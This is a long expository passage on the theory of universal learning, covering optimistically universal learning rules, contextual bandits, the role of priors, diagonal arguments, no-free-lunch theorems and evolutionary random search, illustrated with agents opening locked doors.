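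Devroye and colleagues prove that even a universally consistent rule can learn arbitrarily slowly. For any learning rule and any sequence of positive numbers a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ a₃ … that converges to zero, with a₁ at most 1/16, there is a distribution with L* = 0 under which the rule's expected error after n examples is at least a_n, for every n. The sequence could stay at 0.01 for the first trillion terms. So for every rule, there is a distribution under which perfect prediction is possible but the rule's expected error is still at least 1 percent after a trillion examples.

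To see why, imagine infinitely many types of door, each rarer than the one before. For each type, a coin toss decides in advance whether its doors are all locked or all unlocked. After n examples, the learner has seen at most n types and can only guess about the rest. If, for every n, the types after the n-th make up at least a fraction 8a_n of all doors, the learner errs on at least a fraction 4a_n of doors, on average over the coin tosses. A further calculation shows that a single outcome of the tosses can keep the error at a_n or more for every n.

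In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) proved an earlier version in which the error exceeds the chosen sequence infinitely often. These results show slow learning on a single problem because they use the same distribution for all n, while many other lower bounds choose a new bad distribution for each n (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995). Extra assumptions about the distribution can give a convergence rate, but Devroye and colleagues note that the learner can't confirm such assumptions from its data.

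### The optimist's assumption

Independent draws are a poor model of an agent walking through a building, because the next door is usually close to the last one. Researchers have weakened the independence assumption in several ways, but Hanneke objects that they chose the replacements largely for convenience. He argues that anyone who sets out to achieve a goal has already assumed that the goal is achievable. This *optimist's assumption* is therefore the weakest one can make, and the ideal strategy would need no other, so that if it failed, "no other strategy could have succeeded".

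To make this exact, Hanneke separates the *process*, which determines what items appear and in what order, from the *target function*, which gives the right answer for each item. The process can be random, and each item can depend on earlier ones in any way. If the learner finds out the right answer after each guess, the definitions are:

- Learning is *possible* under a process if some rule's share of mistakes shrinks to zero, with probability 1, for every target function. This rule may be tailor-made for the process.
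- A rule is *optimistically universal* if it succeeds in this sense under every process for which learning is possible.

A learning rule that succeeds whenever success is possible meets the universal problem-solving criterion for the task of learning a function. The process corresponds to the environment, and the target function corresponds to the problem. "Possible" falls between "achievable" and "findable", because the tailor-made rule can be designed for the process but not for the target. If it could also be designed for the target, it would never make a mistake, and learning would be possible under every process. "Solved" also has a different meaning here, since the learner may keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

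Hanneke also proves that if there are infinitely many possible items, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether learning is possible, so the optimist has to assume that it is.

### Which processes allow learning

Suppose someone divides all possible items into a numbered list of cells before the data arrive. Hanneke's condition is that, for every such division, the number of cells the process has visited by time T becomes a vanishing share of T with probability 1.

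An agent that walks along an endless corridor, passing doors 1, 2, 3 and so on, fails the condition. If every door is its own cell, the agent has visited T cells by time T. If coin tosses decide which doors are locked, the earlier doors give no information about the next one, so any rule that predicts whether the next door is locked errs half the time on average. Every rule must therefore fail for some target function. The same reasoning applies to any process that keeps entering new cells at a steady rate, because coin tosses could decide the answer for each cell.

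Now suppose the agent returns to the start after each round, visiting door 1 in the first round, doors 1 and 2 in the second, doors 1, 2 and 3 in the third, and so on. After 1,000 rounds it has made 500,500 visits to 1,000 doors, so it has entered at most 1,000 cells. A learner that simply memorises answers makes at most one mistake per door, so it is wrong on at most about 0.2 percent of visits. After a million rounds, it is wrong on at most about 0.0002 percent.

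Memorising isn't always enough. If each item is a random number between 0 and 1, no item comes up twice, but a rule that compares similar items can still learn. The process meets the condition because, however the interval is divided into cells, finitely many of them contain nearly all the probability. For example, if the cells are the upper half of the interval, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on, a million random numbers fall into only about 20 of them.

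### Three kinds of access to the answers

How much a learner has to know in advance depends on what it finds out along the way. Hanneke compares three settings. An *inductive* learner studies n items with their answers and then never changes its prediction rule. A *self-adaptive* learner also gets answers only for the first n items, but it can adjust its predictions as it sees more items. An *online* learner gets the answer after every prediction.

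Online learning can succeed in some cases where inductive learning cannot, as the example of the agent that starts again after each round shows. An inductive learner that has studied the first 100 doors knows nothing about the later doors, which soon account for almost all visits. Inductive learning is possible only if, for any numbered list of cells, the share of visits that go to cells after the nth shrinks to zero as n grows. All stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time, meet this stricter condition.

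Self-adaptive learners see additional items without their answers, but they can learn under exactly the same processes as inductive learners. Hanneke proves that, at least if the items form a continuum, like positions along a corridor, an optimistically universal rule, which learns under all of these processes, exists for self-adaptive learners but not for inductive ones. Each process still has some inductive rule that works for it.

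Hanneke could not settle the online case, so in *Open Problem* (2021) he offered $5,000 for determining whether an optimistically universal online rule exists, and $1,000 for determining whether his necessary condition on cells is also sufficient. Memorising was already known to work if the process is deterministic or if the possible items can be numbered. *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss* (2021) then reduced the general question to the case of yes-or-no answers.

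Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered yes to both questions. Copying the single nearest neighbour is not optimistically universal, because in some processes a few misleading items are the nearest neighbour again and again. Stone's rule with k = √n also fails for some processes. Blanchard fixes the nearest-neighbour rule by deleting an item from memory once the learner has copied its answer twice, so no stored item can cause more than two mistakes. He proves this rule succeeds under every process that meets Hanneke's condition.

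The result requires a limit on the loss from a single mistake. Without that limit, learning is possible only under processes that visit finitely many different items, where memorising is enough. Blanchard and Jaillet (2022), in *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses*, extend the theory to answers that are noisy, or that an adversary chooses after seeing the learner's past predictions. In this setting, success means doing as well in the long run as any fixed function. For yes-or-no answers, a single rule still succeeds under every process that meets Hanneke's condition.

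### When the learner sees only the result of its own choice

An agent usually finds out what its own action led to, but not what the alternatives would have led to. In each cycle of a *contextual bandit* problem, the agent sees a context (such as a customer's record), picks an action (such as a product to recommend), and receives a reward for that action only. Its actions don't affect later contexts. The agent succeeds if its average reward eventually matches that of any fixed policy.

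In *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*, Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) study the case where the link between context, action and reward never changes. They find that an optimistically universal rule always exists if rewards have an upper limit. With finitely many actions, success is possible under the same processes as when the agent sees all the answers. Their rule looks for a policy that does well across many of the contexts that have rarely come up lately, and learns the best action separately for each context that keeps coming back.

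With infinitely many actions, success is possible under fewer processes. Suppose the agent again visits door 1, then doors 1 and 2, and so on. Door j has a random code of j digits, locks again after each visit, and gives a reward of 1 for the right code. The agent gets one try per visit. If it goes through the codes in order at each door, it eventually opens every door, so it meets the universal problem-solving criterion. But after a million rounds it has found the codes for only about six of the million doors. Its average reward stays close to zero, and no other way of searching does much better, while a policy that always enters the right code gets 1 on every visit.

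If the actions form a continuum, success is impossible without further assumptions. If a dial gives a reward at only one exact setting, chosen at random, an agent that tries one setting after another has no chance of finding it. Blanchard and colleagues recover positive results by assuming that similar actions have similar expected rewards.

Rewards that change over time are a more serious obstacle. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) prove in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* that no optimistically universal rule exists for finitely many actions and a continuum of contexts. They describe this as the first such failure in online learning. It occurs even if the rewards don't depend on the agent's past actions.

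Blanchard and colleagues' proof uses a process that draws random contexts for a while and then repeats the same sequence many times. One action is safe and gives a fairly high reward, while the other gives a random reward that stays the same each time a context comes back. The proof shows that a rule can succeed under this process only if it tries the uncertain action less and less. It then fixes one outcome of all the random draws. An agent could succeed on this fixed sequence by learning the best action for each context separately, since the uncertain action gives a higher reward in some of them. But the rule has nearly stopped trying that action, so it never learns which contexts those are.

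If the rewards can also depend on the agent's past actions, Blanchard and colleagues find that the agent must know in advance a rate that describes how many repeated contexts it can safely treat like new ones. With the right rate, the agent can succeed under any process for which success is possible, but no single rate works for all of these processes.

### A narrower class can be harder to cover

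So far the target could be any function. In *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, Hanneke and Wang (2025) study the case where the learner knows that the target belongs to some smaller class. Their simplest example is the class of *threshold functions*. In terms of doors, every door in a corridor is unlocked up to some point and locked from there on, and the learner doesn't know where that point is.

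For any given learning rule, someone who knows the rule can design a corridor tour that defeats it:

1. The first door is halfway along the corridor. If the rule guesses "locked", the door is unlocked, and if it guesses "unlocked", the door is locked.
2. The answer leaves half of the corridor as possible places for the changeover. The next door is in the middle of that half, and its answer again contradicts the rule's guess.
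3. This continues forever, because half of the remaining stretch is always left.

A deterministic rule is wrong about every door on this tour, even though a single changeover point fits all the answers. If the rule makes random choices, choosing the answers by coin toss makes it wrong half the time on average.

Yet the same tour is easy for a learner that knows the order of the doors. A changeover can split the first million doors in at most 1,000,001 ways. If the learner always guesses with the majority of the remaining possibilities, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes on those doors. No single rule learns all threshold functions under every process, but Hanneke and Wang prove that each process, random or not, has some rule that learns them all.

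They classify other classes by whether a designer can keep such a game going forever. In an infinite *Littlestone tree*, each question concerns one item, and both answers remain possible whatever the earlier answers were. In an infinite *VCL tree*, the first question concerns one item, the second concerns two at once, the third concerns three, and so on, and every combination of answers must remain possible. Thresholds fail this stronger requirement as soon as a question concerns two doors, because the nearer door can't be locked while the farther one is unlocked.

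| Trees that the class has | Example | Is learning possible under every process? | Does one rule cover all learnable processes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | The changeover is at a whole number of metres | yes | yes |
| Infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | The changeover can be anywhere | yes | no |
| Infinite VCL tree | All functions | no | for some classes, including this one |

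In the whole-metre case, a learner can guess "unlocked" until it meets a locked door. If that door is 1,000 metres along an endless corridor, at most 1,000 changeover points remain, and the learner can find the right one with at most nine more mistakes. It always makes finitely many mistakes, but nobody can set a limit in advance.

Blanchard's rule is optimistically universal for the class of all functions, but no rule is optimistically universal for the smaller class of threshold functions. Such a rule has to succeed under every process that makes learning possible, and knowing more about the target makes learning possible under more processes. For example, if the target can be any function, no rule can learn it on the tour that keeps halving the corridor, because the tour never visits the same door twice. If the target is known to be a threshold, learning is possible on that tour, so a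 universal rule has to succeed there too.

*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) is about a learner that knows the whole sequence of items in advance and may have infinitely many possible answers to choose from. For any class learnable in this setting, the best possible number of mistakes either stays bounded on each sequence or grows logarithmically with time.

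No single policy succeeds on every threshold, just as none opens every safe that allows one try. But a wrong guess about a threshold destroys nothing, and the learner gets the right answer afterwards. An agent can therefore fail the criterion in a world without traps, because different conditions call for different strategies and the agent never learns from experience which one to use.

### From prediction to reinforcement learning

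In all of these settings, the learner has no influence over which items it sees, whereas an agent in a building affects what it sees next by choosing which door to open. Blanchard and colleagues present their work on changing rewards as a step towards analysing reinforcement learning, but their theorems are about bandits. There doesn't seem to be a comparable theory for agents whose actions have lasting effects.

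*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) is about agents that act as if they were in the most rewarding environment that still fits their history. It proves that these agents are asymptotically optimal for finite and compact classes of environments. A compact class is roughly one that finitely many environments can approximate as closely as one likes. Despite its title, the paper is not about finding the weakest assumption under which an agent can succeed.

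Extending Hanneke's definition requires deciding what information the tailor-made policy may use. If it may use full information about the environment, the world with two locking doors rules out an optimistically universal agent. If it may use only the class of environments, the definition becomes trivial, because any policy that proves success possible throughout the class is already the policy being sought. Hanneke avoids both extremes by revealing the process and hiding the target. It is much less clear what to reveal in a general environment, though the tailor-made policy clearly must not use the locations of traps unless the agent can discover them safely.

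The nearest existing result is probably Ryabko and Hutter's theorem about value-stable environments, where an agent can recover from mistakes quickly enough for one policy to succeed in every environment on a list. But value-stability isn't necessary for success, so the theorem assumes more than just that success is possible.

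## Whether a guarantee can hold without a prior

Value-stability is something a designer assumes before the agent has any experience, so one could call it a kind of prior. The word usually refers to a probability, but people use it for at least four different things:

- *Probabilities over environments.* The agent starts out, say, 90 percent sure that the building is behind the left door.
- *A weighting of programs.* The agent tries some programs or answers sooner than others, or gives them more time, without necessarily believing anything about them.
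- *A restricted class of hypotheses.* The agent considers only some possibilities, such as changeover points at a whole number of metres.
- *Structural assumptions.* Whoever proves the guarantee takes it for granted that the environment has a reset, for example, or no traps.

Whether the universal problem-solving criterion needs a prior depends on which of these one means.

### A weighting changes only the waiting time

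Universal search needs a weighting of programs because it can't give infinitely many programs equal shares of its time. But any weighting works if every program gets a positive share. A program that needs t steps and gets a share w of the time finishes after about t/w steps of the whole search. Levin's bound is the special case in which shorter programs get larger shares.

Suppose one program finds the code for door A and another finds the code for door B, each in 100 steps. One agent gives the program for door A one step in a thousand and the program for door B one step in a billion, so it opens door A within about 100,000 steps and door B within about 100 billion. A second agent swaps the two shares, so it may open door B first. Both agents open both doors, because any share above zero eventually gives a program the 100 steps it needs. On a computer that does a billion steps per second,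 even the longer wait is less than two minutes.

The weighting matters much more for an agent with a deadline. In a billion steps, such an agent can run at most a billion programs, and the weighting determines which ones. The criterion sets no deadline, so it requires some weighting, but the weighting need not be good.

### Probabilities over environments

A similar result holds for prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a predictor that watches a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each next bit. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of a numbered list of hypotheses. Hypothesis i starts with a weight w(i) above zero, and its weight grows if it predicts better than the others. If one of the hypotheses is true, the predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones with probability 1, whatever the initial weights.

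The weights affect only the cost of learning. Let the cost of a prediction be −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to a whole sequence x, and ξ(x) the probability that the average gives to it. Since w(i) × μᵢ(x) is one of the terms that make up ξ(x), ξ(x) is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

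> total cost of the average − total cost of hypothesis i ≤ −log₂ w(i)

for sequences of any length. If the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand, the predictor loses at most about 10 bits compared with someone who knew the truth from the start. With a weight of one in a billion, it loses at most about 30. A share of one in a billion would make a search a billion times longer, so prediction seems far more forgiving of a bad weighting. However, the bound doesn't count the computing time needed to run all the hypotheses.

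Positive prior weights on environments may not be enough for an agent that acts, because a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever seeing evidence against that prior. But an agent can meet the criterion without assigning probabilities to environments. Levin's search does this for checkable problems, and LAE, the layered exploration algorithm, does it for reachable states if there is a reset.

### An environment that copies the agent

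It is harder to do without a restricted class of hypotheses. Suppose an agent is a deterministic program π that presses either a left or a right button in every cycle. Someone who has the program can build a room with one door that works like this:

1. A computer in the room runs a copy of π on the history so far and notes which button the copy would press.
2. The agent presses a button.
3. If the agent's press differs from the copy's, the door opens. Otherwise it stays shut.

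The agent and the copy run the same program on the same history, so they always press the same button and the door never opens. The room is computable because π always chooses a button after finitely many steps and the room only has to compare two presses. If π presses left in the first cycle, any agent that presses right in that cycle gets out at once, so the door is easy for other agents to open.

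Every deterministic computable agent therefore fails to solve some achievable problem in some computable environment. The argument is called *diagonal* because, if you list the agents down the side of a table and the environments built for them along the top, each agent fails in the environment on the diagonal. Lattimore and Hutter used the same idea to show that no deterministic computable agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

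Randomness helps if the agent can keep trying. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each press escapes in the first cycle half the time, and eventually with probability 1, because the room can't copy the coin. It would also escape from every other room of this kind. Random numbers generated by an ordinary program wouldn't help, since the copy would generate the same ones.

If mistakes are permanent, even real randomness helps little. The room can be programmed to calculate how likely the agent is to press each button and treat the less likely press as the right one. Suppose ten right presses in a row open the door, but one wrong press seals it. The agent gets out at most about once in 1,000 runs, while an agent designed for that room always gets out.

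### Putnam's universal learning machine

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's project of defining the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam treated this project as an attempt to design a universal learning machine, which would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

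Putnam proved that no computable method can meet both conditions. Suppose a method gives a probability that the next ball from a machine will be red. If that probability is above one half, the machine produces a black ball, and otherwise it produces a red one. The resulting sequence is computable if the method is, but the method never gives a probability above one half to the colour that comes next.

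For example, a simple method might estimate the probability of red as the share of red balls so far, after adding one imaginary ball of each colour. The estimate starts at one half, so the first ball is red. It then rises to two thirds, so the second ball is black and the estimate falls back to one half. The colours alternate forever, and the method never detects the pattern. A better method would detect it, but the same recipe would then produce a different sequence on which that method fails.

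Putnam thought that scientists could avoid the problem by proposing hypotheses over time and always using the earliest proposal that still fits the data. This procedure eventually settles on the true hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg objects that the procedure doesn't specify where the proposals come from. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a source that supplied them all would itself be incomputable. If Putnam's scientists may use such a source, a method based on probabilities may use it too.

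A weaker goal is a predictor that does nearly as well as every computable predictor, much as Hanneke's optimistically universal rules succeed whenever success is possible. An average over all computable predictors achieves this, by the bound above. But this average isn't computable either. If it were, Putnam's recipe would produce a computable sequence that defeats it.

Solomonoff and Levin tried to get closer by allowing a weaker kind of computability. A program can approximate the probability that their predictor gives to any finite sequence, using estimates that only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate these ratios in the same way.

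Suppose a program could estimate the probabilities of a predictor that has been proved to learn every computable sequence. A second program could then build a sequence by adding ones until the estimate shows that the predictor gives another one a probability above one half, adding a zero, and repeating the process. It would always reach the next zero, because the predictor would learn the pattern if only ones followed. The sequence would therefore be computable, yet the predictor would give infinitely many of its zeros a probability below one half, which contradicts the proof. Sterkenburg finds the same conflict at every higher level of a standard scale of incomputability.

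Putnam also wanted a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which makes the problem harder. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines priors over statements that can include arithmetic. If a prior gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no arithmetical formula can even define it. Otherwise "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Requiring probability 1 only for provable statements allows priors that a formula can define, but the most natural ones are still not computable.

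### Being right without knowing it

In the 1960s E. Mark Gold proposed a model of learning that suits Putnam's scientists well. A learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and names a grammar after each. It *identifies the language in the limit* if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then stays with a correct grammar. The learner doesn't have to know when this has happened, so it meets the basic version of the criterion but not one that requires it to recognise its success.

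If a program can list the hypotheses in some class, a learner can always use the first one on the list that fits its observations. If the true hypothesis is twelfth, the learner abandons at most 11 others first. The order of the list again affects only how long success takes. No program can list the class of all computable sequences, though, so this method doesn't work for that class.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures how much a predictor has to know in advance to learn a large class of sequences. He uses Gold's standard, under which a predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Every predictor fails to learn some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor, because a short program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns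 every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

Legg also describes a predictor that is barely more complex than this minimum. Its designer gives it a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits never stop producing symbols. In round k, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then finds one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol. After enough rounds, only the h programs that never stop can produce that many symbols, and one of them generates the true sequence. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate h for every n, so the designer has to supply it.

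A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts zero will learn any sequence that begins with a million random bits and then continues with zeros forever. But a simple predictor can't learn all sequences of even moderate complexity.

Legg shows that, beyond a certain n, a given formal system can't prove of any predictor that it learns every sequence up to complexity n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. That would make the predictor simple, but a predictor that learns all those sequences has to be complex. Some strong guarantees may therefore be true of a particular program even though nobody can prove them.

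### Why the argument doesn't stop universal search

Levin's search is a short program that solves problems with arbitrarily complex answers. This is compatible with Legg's result because a search can try any number of wrong answers to the same question, whereas a predictor has to answer each question once before moving to the next.

In the room that copies the agent, the door lets the agent keep trying, but the right button is always whichever one the agent isn't about to press. The guarantee for universal search doesn't cover problems whose right answer changes like this.

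Suppose the builder has to choose a code before the agent arrives and can't change it afterwards. The builder can simulate the agent's first million tries and choose a code that isn't among them. This delays the agent but can't keep it out, because an agent that tries every code will eventually try that one.

### No free lunch

Another well-known argument for priors concerns averages. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, study algorithms that search for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points. Each algorithm evaluates the function at one point and then picks another. They prove that all such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions. For example, an algorithm that always moves towards higher values finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards lower values.

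The same holds for some smaller sets of functions, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, explain. It is enough that all functions in the set are equally likely and that rearranging the points of one always gives another function in the set. A door with three possible codes, exactly one of which is correct, is a small example. The table gives the number of tries that two agents need:

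| Correct code | Agent that tries 1, 2, 3 | Agent that tries 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The first agent is faster if the code is 1 or 2, but it loses that advantage if the code is 3. With N codes, every order needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average.

Both agents always open the door within three tries. An agent that typed 1 forever would fail in two cases out of three, but Wolpert and Macready's theorem doesn't cover it. They count only visits to new points, so each of their algorithms eventually visits every point and finds the best one. Their theorem is about the average speed of agents that are all certain to succeed, so it doesn't conflict with a guarantee of eventual success.

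Similar theorems apply to learning from examples, where the learner can't search exhaustively because it has to judge cases it hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two hypothetical scientists who use different learning algorithms. Without further assumptions, there is no reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

The averages in these theorems also depend on a prior. Wolpert and Macready note that their result can be read as a statement about a uniform prior, under which every function is equally likely. Almost all functions look random, so an agent with this prior can learn almost nothing from the values it has seen. Everitt and colleagues instead give each function f a weight proportional to 2^(−K(f)), which favours simple functions. They prove that under this prior some algorithms do better than others on average, a "free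 lunch", if the set of points is large enough.

The free lunch is small, however, because some simple functions are hard to search. Consider a function on N points that is 1 at a single point and 0 at all the others, like a keypad with one correct code. Naming that point is enough to describe the function, and takes about 20 bits if N is a million. Functions of this kind therefore keep at least some fixed share c of the total weight, however large N is, and this share is spread evenly over the possible positions. Any algorithm needs at least (N + 1)/2 tries on average to find the right point in these cases, so the overall average is at least c(N + 1)/2.

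If c were 1 percent, an agent would need at least 5,000 tries on average for a million points and at least 5 million for a billion. Everitt and colleagues add that c may be so small that the result has little practical importance. The result still shows that a preference for simplicity can't make search fast in general.

### What the guarantee has to assume

Structural assumptions are harder to avoid than probabilities. For example, a guarantee for the hall with two locking doors requires either ruling out one version of the world or assuming that the agent can come back.

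One could describe the assumption that an environment has no traps as a prior that gives zero probability to every environment with a trap, but an agent that searches never uses that probability. It behaves the same way whether or not the assumption is true. For example, if a safe destroys its contents after one wrong code, the agent still enters its first guess as it would at an ordinary keypad, and probably destroys the contents.

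## Solving without inference: random trial and evolution

A search can succeed without predicting anything. The random wanderer has no memory, yet it eventually visits every state of a finite communicating environment. Evolution is a more impressive case, because it has produced eyes and wings without anyone predicting what would work. Mathematicians have worked out when such processes are certain to succeed and how long they take.

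### Two conditions for success

Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, study searches for the lowest value of a function. The function might give the amount of fuel an engine burns at each setting of its dials. At each step, the search draws a setting at random, measures it and decides whether to move there. With probability 1, it gets as close as you like to the lowest value if it meets two conditions:

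- *It keeps the best.* The current setting never gets worse, and it is always at least as good as the latest draw.
- *It keeps trying everywhere.* For every region of settings with a positive volume, the probability of missing that region forever is zero.

The proof defines a good setting as one whose value is within some small margin of the lowest. Once the search has drawn a good setting, it can't move to a bad one, because it never accepts a worse value. So it can be at a bad setting after k steps only if all k draws have missed the good region, and the probability of that shrinks to zero as k grows. If good settings make up 1 percent of the volume and all settings are equally likely, the probability that 500 draws all miss them is 0.7 percent.

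The search may try a region less and less often, as long as the probability of trying it doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose it tries a region with probability 1/k in step k, starting with step 2. The probability that it has still missed the region by step N is 1/N, which shrinks to zero. If it tries the region with probability 1/k² instead, there is an even chance that it never tries the region at all.

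The guarantee doesn't cover a perfect setting that is completely isolated. Solis and Wets give the example of a function that equals x² everywhere except at x = 1, where it is −10. A random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1, so the search settles near 0.

The search also has no good stopping rule. If one knew the minimum probability that each draw would be good, one could calculate how many draws are enough. But Solis and Wets point out that people who resort to random search seldom know this minimum. After any number of draws, some region remains untried, and the lowest value could be there.

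Many practical methods draw only settings close to the current one. Solis and Wets say that these methods do better on well-behaved functions, but that it is easy to find a function on which any given one gets stuck. They got their best results by repeatedly picking a random setting from the whole range and then searching locally from there.

### A genetic algorithm that loses what it finds

A *genetic algorithm* imitates evolution with a population of bit strings, each a candidate solution with a score called its fitness. In every generation, the algorithm does the following:

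1. It recombines pieces of different strings (crossover).
2. It flips each bit with some small probability (mutation).
3. It draws the next generation from the resulting strings, giving each a chance proportional to its fitness (selection).

Rudolph (1994) proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that the standard genetic algorithm never converges to the best solution, regardless of the initial population or crossover method. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, so there is always some chance that the best string is missing, and the algorithm finds and loses it infinitely often. If strings have 100 bits and the mutation rate is 1 percent, mutation damages any given copy of the best string 63 percent of the time.

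Rudolph fixes this by adding a "super individual", a copy of the best string so far that takes no part in breeding. The probability that the population, including this copy, contains the best solution then converges to 1. He concludes that convergence comes from the "algorithmic trick" of keeping track of the best solution found so far and isn't an inherent property of the genetic algorithm. His *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* extends the theory from bit strings to arbitrary search spaces.

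The forgetful version meets the universal problem-solving criterion if finding the best string once counts as solving the problem, as when the string is the code for a door that stays open. The basic criterion therefore requires only that the search keeps trying strings from the whole search space. The agent must also keep the best string it has found if it has to solve the problem again on demand.

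### Parts that must all come right

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units that adapts by random trial. When a variable leaves its safe range, the machine switches its connections to another random setting, which it keeps for as long as the variables stay in range.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) calculates how long this method takes when one setting has to suit several environments. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes one second on average to find a setting for one. It then takes 100 seconds to find a setting that suits three environments and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suits twenty. Ashby wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure", but the criterion rejects this view of time.

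In the book's second edition, published in 1960, Ashby compares three ways of getting many parts right. Imagine a row of wheels, each of which stops at A or B when someone spins it. The aim is for every wheel to show A. With 1,000 wheels, an even chance of A and B, and one second per spin, the average times are as follows:

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Spin all the wheels again and again until they all show A at once | about 3 × 10^293 years |
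| Spin one wheel until it shows A, then move on to the next | 33 minutes |
| Spin all the wheels together, but leave alone any that show A | 11 seconds |

None of the three methods uses prediction. The last two are fast because they keep partial successes. This works only if the agent can see whether each wheel is right and can spin one wheel without disturbing the others. It wouldn't work on an ordinary keypad, because the door stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are.

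Ashby argued that brains must therefore consist of partly independent parts. In his example, a learner driver who can barely keep the car in the middle of the road steers towards the pavement with every change of gear, while a skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering. The homeostat has no such independence, so when it adapts to a second environment it usually destroys its adaptation to the first.

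The homeostat is also vulnerable to sudden dangers, because it changes its connections only after a variable has started to go wrong. If one position releases a powerful spring that pulls the machine out of its safe range, the homeostat does nothing to avoid moving into that position. Ashby observes that animals often fail in the same way, which is why traps and tasteless poisons work.

### Smooth landscapes, needles and false trails

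Keeping partial successes helps only if they lead towards a full success. A very simple evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single string of n bits, shows how much difference this makes. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original if the copy is at least as fit. Every possible string has some chance of being tried in each round.

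In a smooth landscape, the fitness of a string is the number of correct bits. If k bits are wrong, the copy corrects one of them and leaves the rest alone with a probability of at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore at most en/k rounds. Adding up these waits gives

> average number of rounds ≤ en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 100 bits, this is about 1,400 rounds.

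Now suppose that only the correct string has a fitness of 1 and all others have 0, a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Every incorrect copy is as fit as the original, so the string changes at random, and finding the correct one takes around 10^30 rounds. A stricter algorithm that accepted only improvements would take far longer. If half the bits were wrong at the start, it would have to correct all 50 in a single copy, which would take about 10^100 rounds.

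A landscape can also be misleading. Suppose the correct string is still the best, but otherwise fitness rises with the number of wrong bits. The algorithm soon reaches the string in which every bit is wrong and can escape only by flipping all 100 bits at once. That takes about 10^200 rounds on average, whereas an agent that lists all strings in order needs at most about 10^30 tries. The algorithm is much faster than listing on the smooth landscape and much slower here, as one might expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Still, it finds the best string in all three landscapes with probability 1.

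In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked a similar question about biology: how does the time a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function depend on the sequence's length, L? They estimated that on many fitness landscapes the time grows exponentially with L, even if there are many target sequences and each is surrounded by a broad region in which selection favours getting closer.

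Selection can't guide a population that never reaches the slope, however broad the slope is. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence of 1,000 letters matches a target in about 250 places. If selection starts to help only once half the letters match, about one random sequence in 10^64 is on the slope. A million separate populations would speed up the search by at most a factor of a million, which is tiny compared with 10^64.

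Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a process in which the time to reach the target grows only as a power of L. Some mechanism, such as gene duplication, keeps producing copies of a sequence that is already a few steps from the target. Most copies mutate away from the target, but the steady supply allows many attempts. For example, if a sequence of 1,000 letters has two wrong letters, the next two random changes correct both about once in 4.5 million attempts. A large population could make that many attempts, but the process works only if evolution has already produced a sequence close to the target.

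### Is a slow process intelligent?

Arjonilla and Kobayashi argue that evolution is an intelligent process even though it has no models, because efficiency isn't part of its goal. A model of the world helps an agent avoid trying things that won't work. A process can do without one if the number of attempts it makes doesn't matter.

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, defines a goal as a pair of states, a start and an end, and says that an agent learns a set of goals efficiently if the exploration it typically needs stays below some target. He argues that this requires suitable built-in information about the environment, which he calls "microconcepts". An agent without them is limited to blind search until evolution or luck supplies them.

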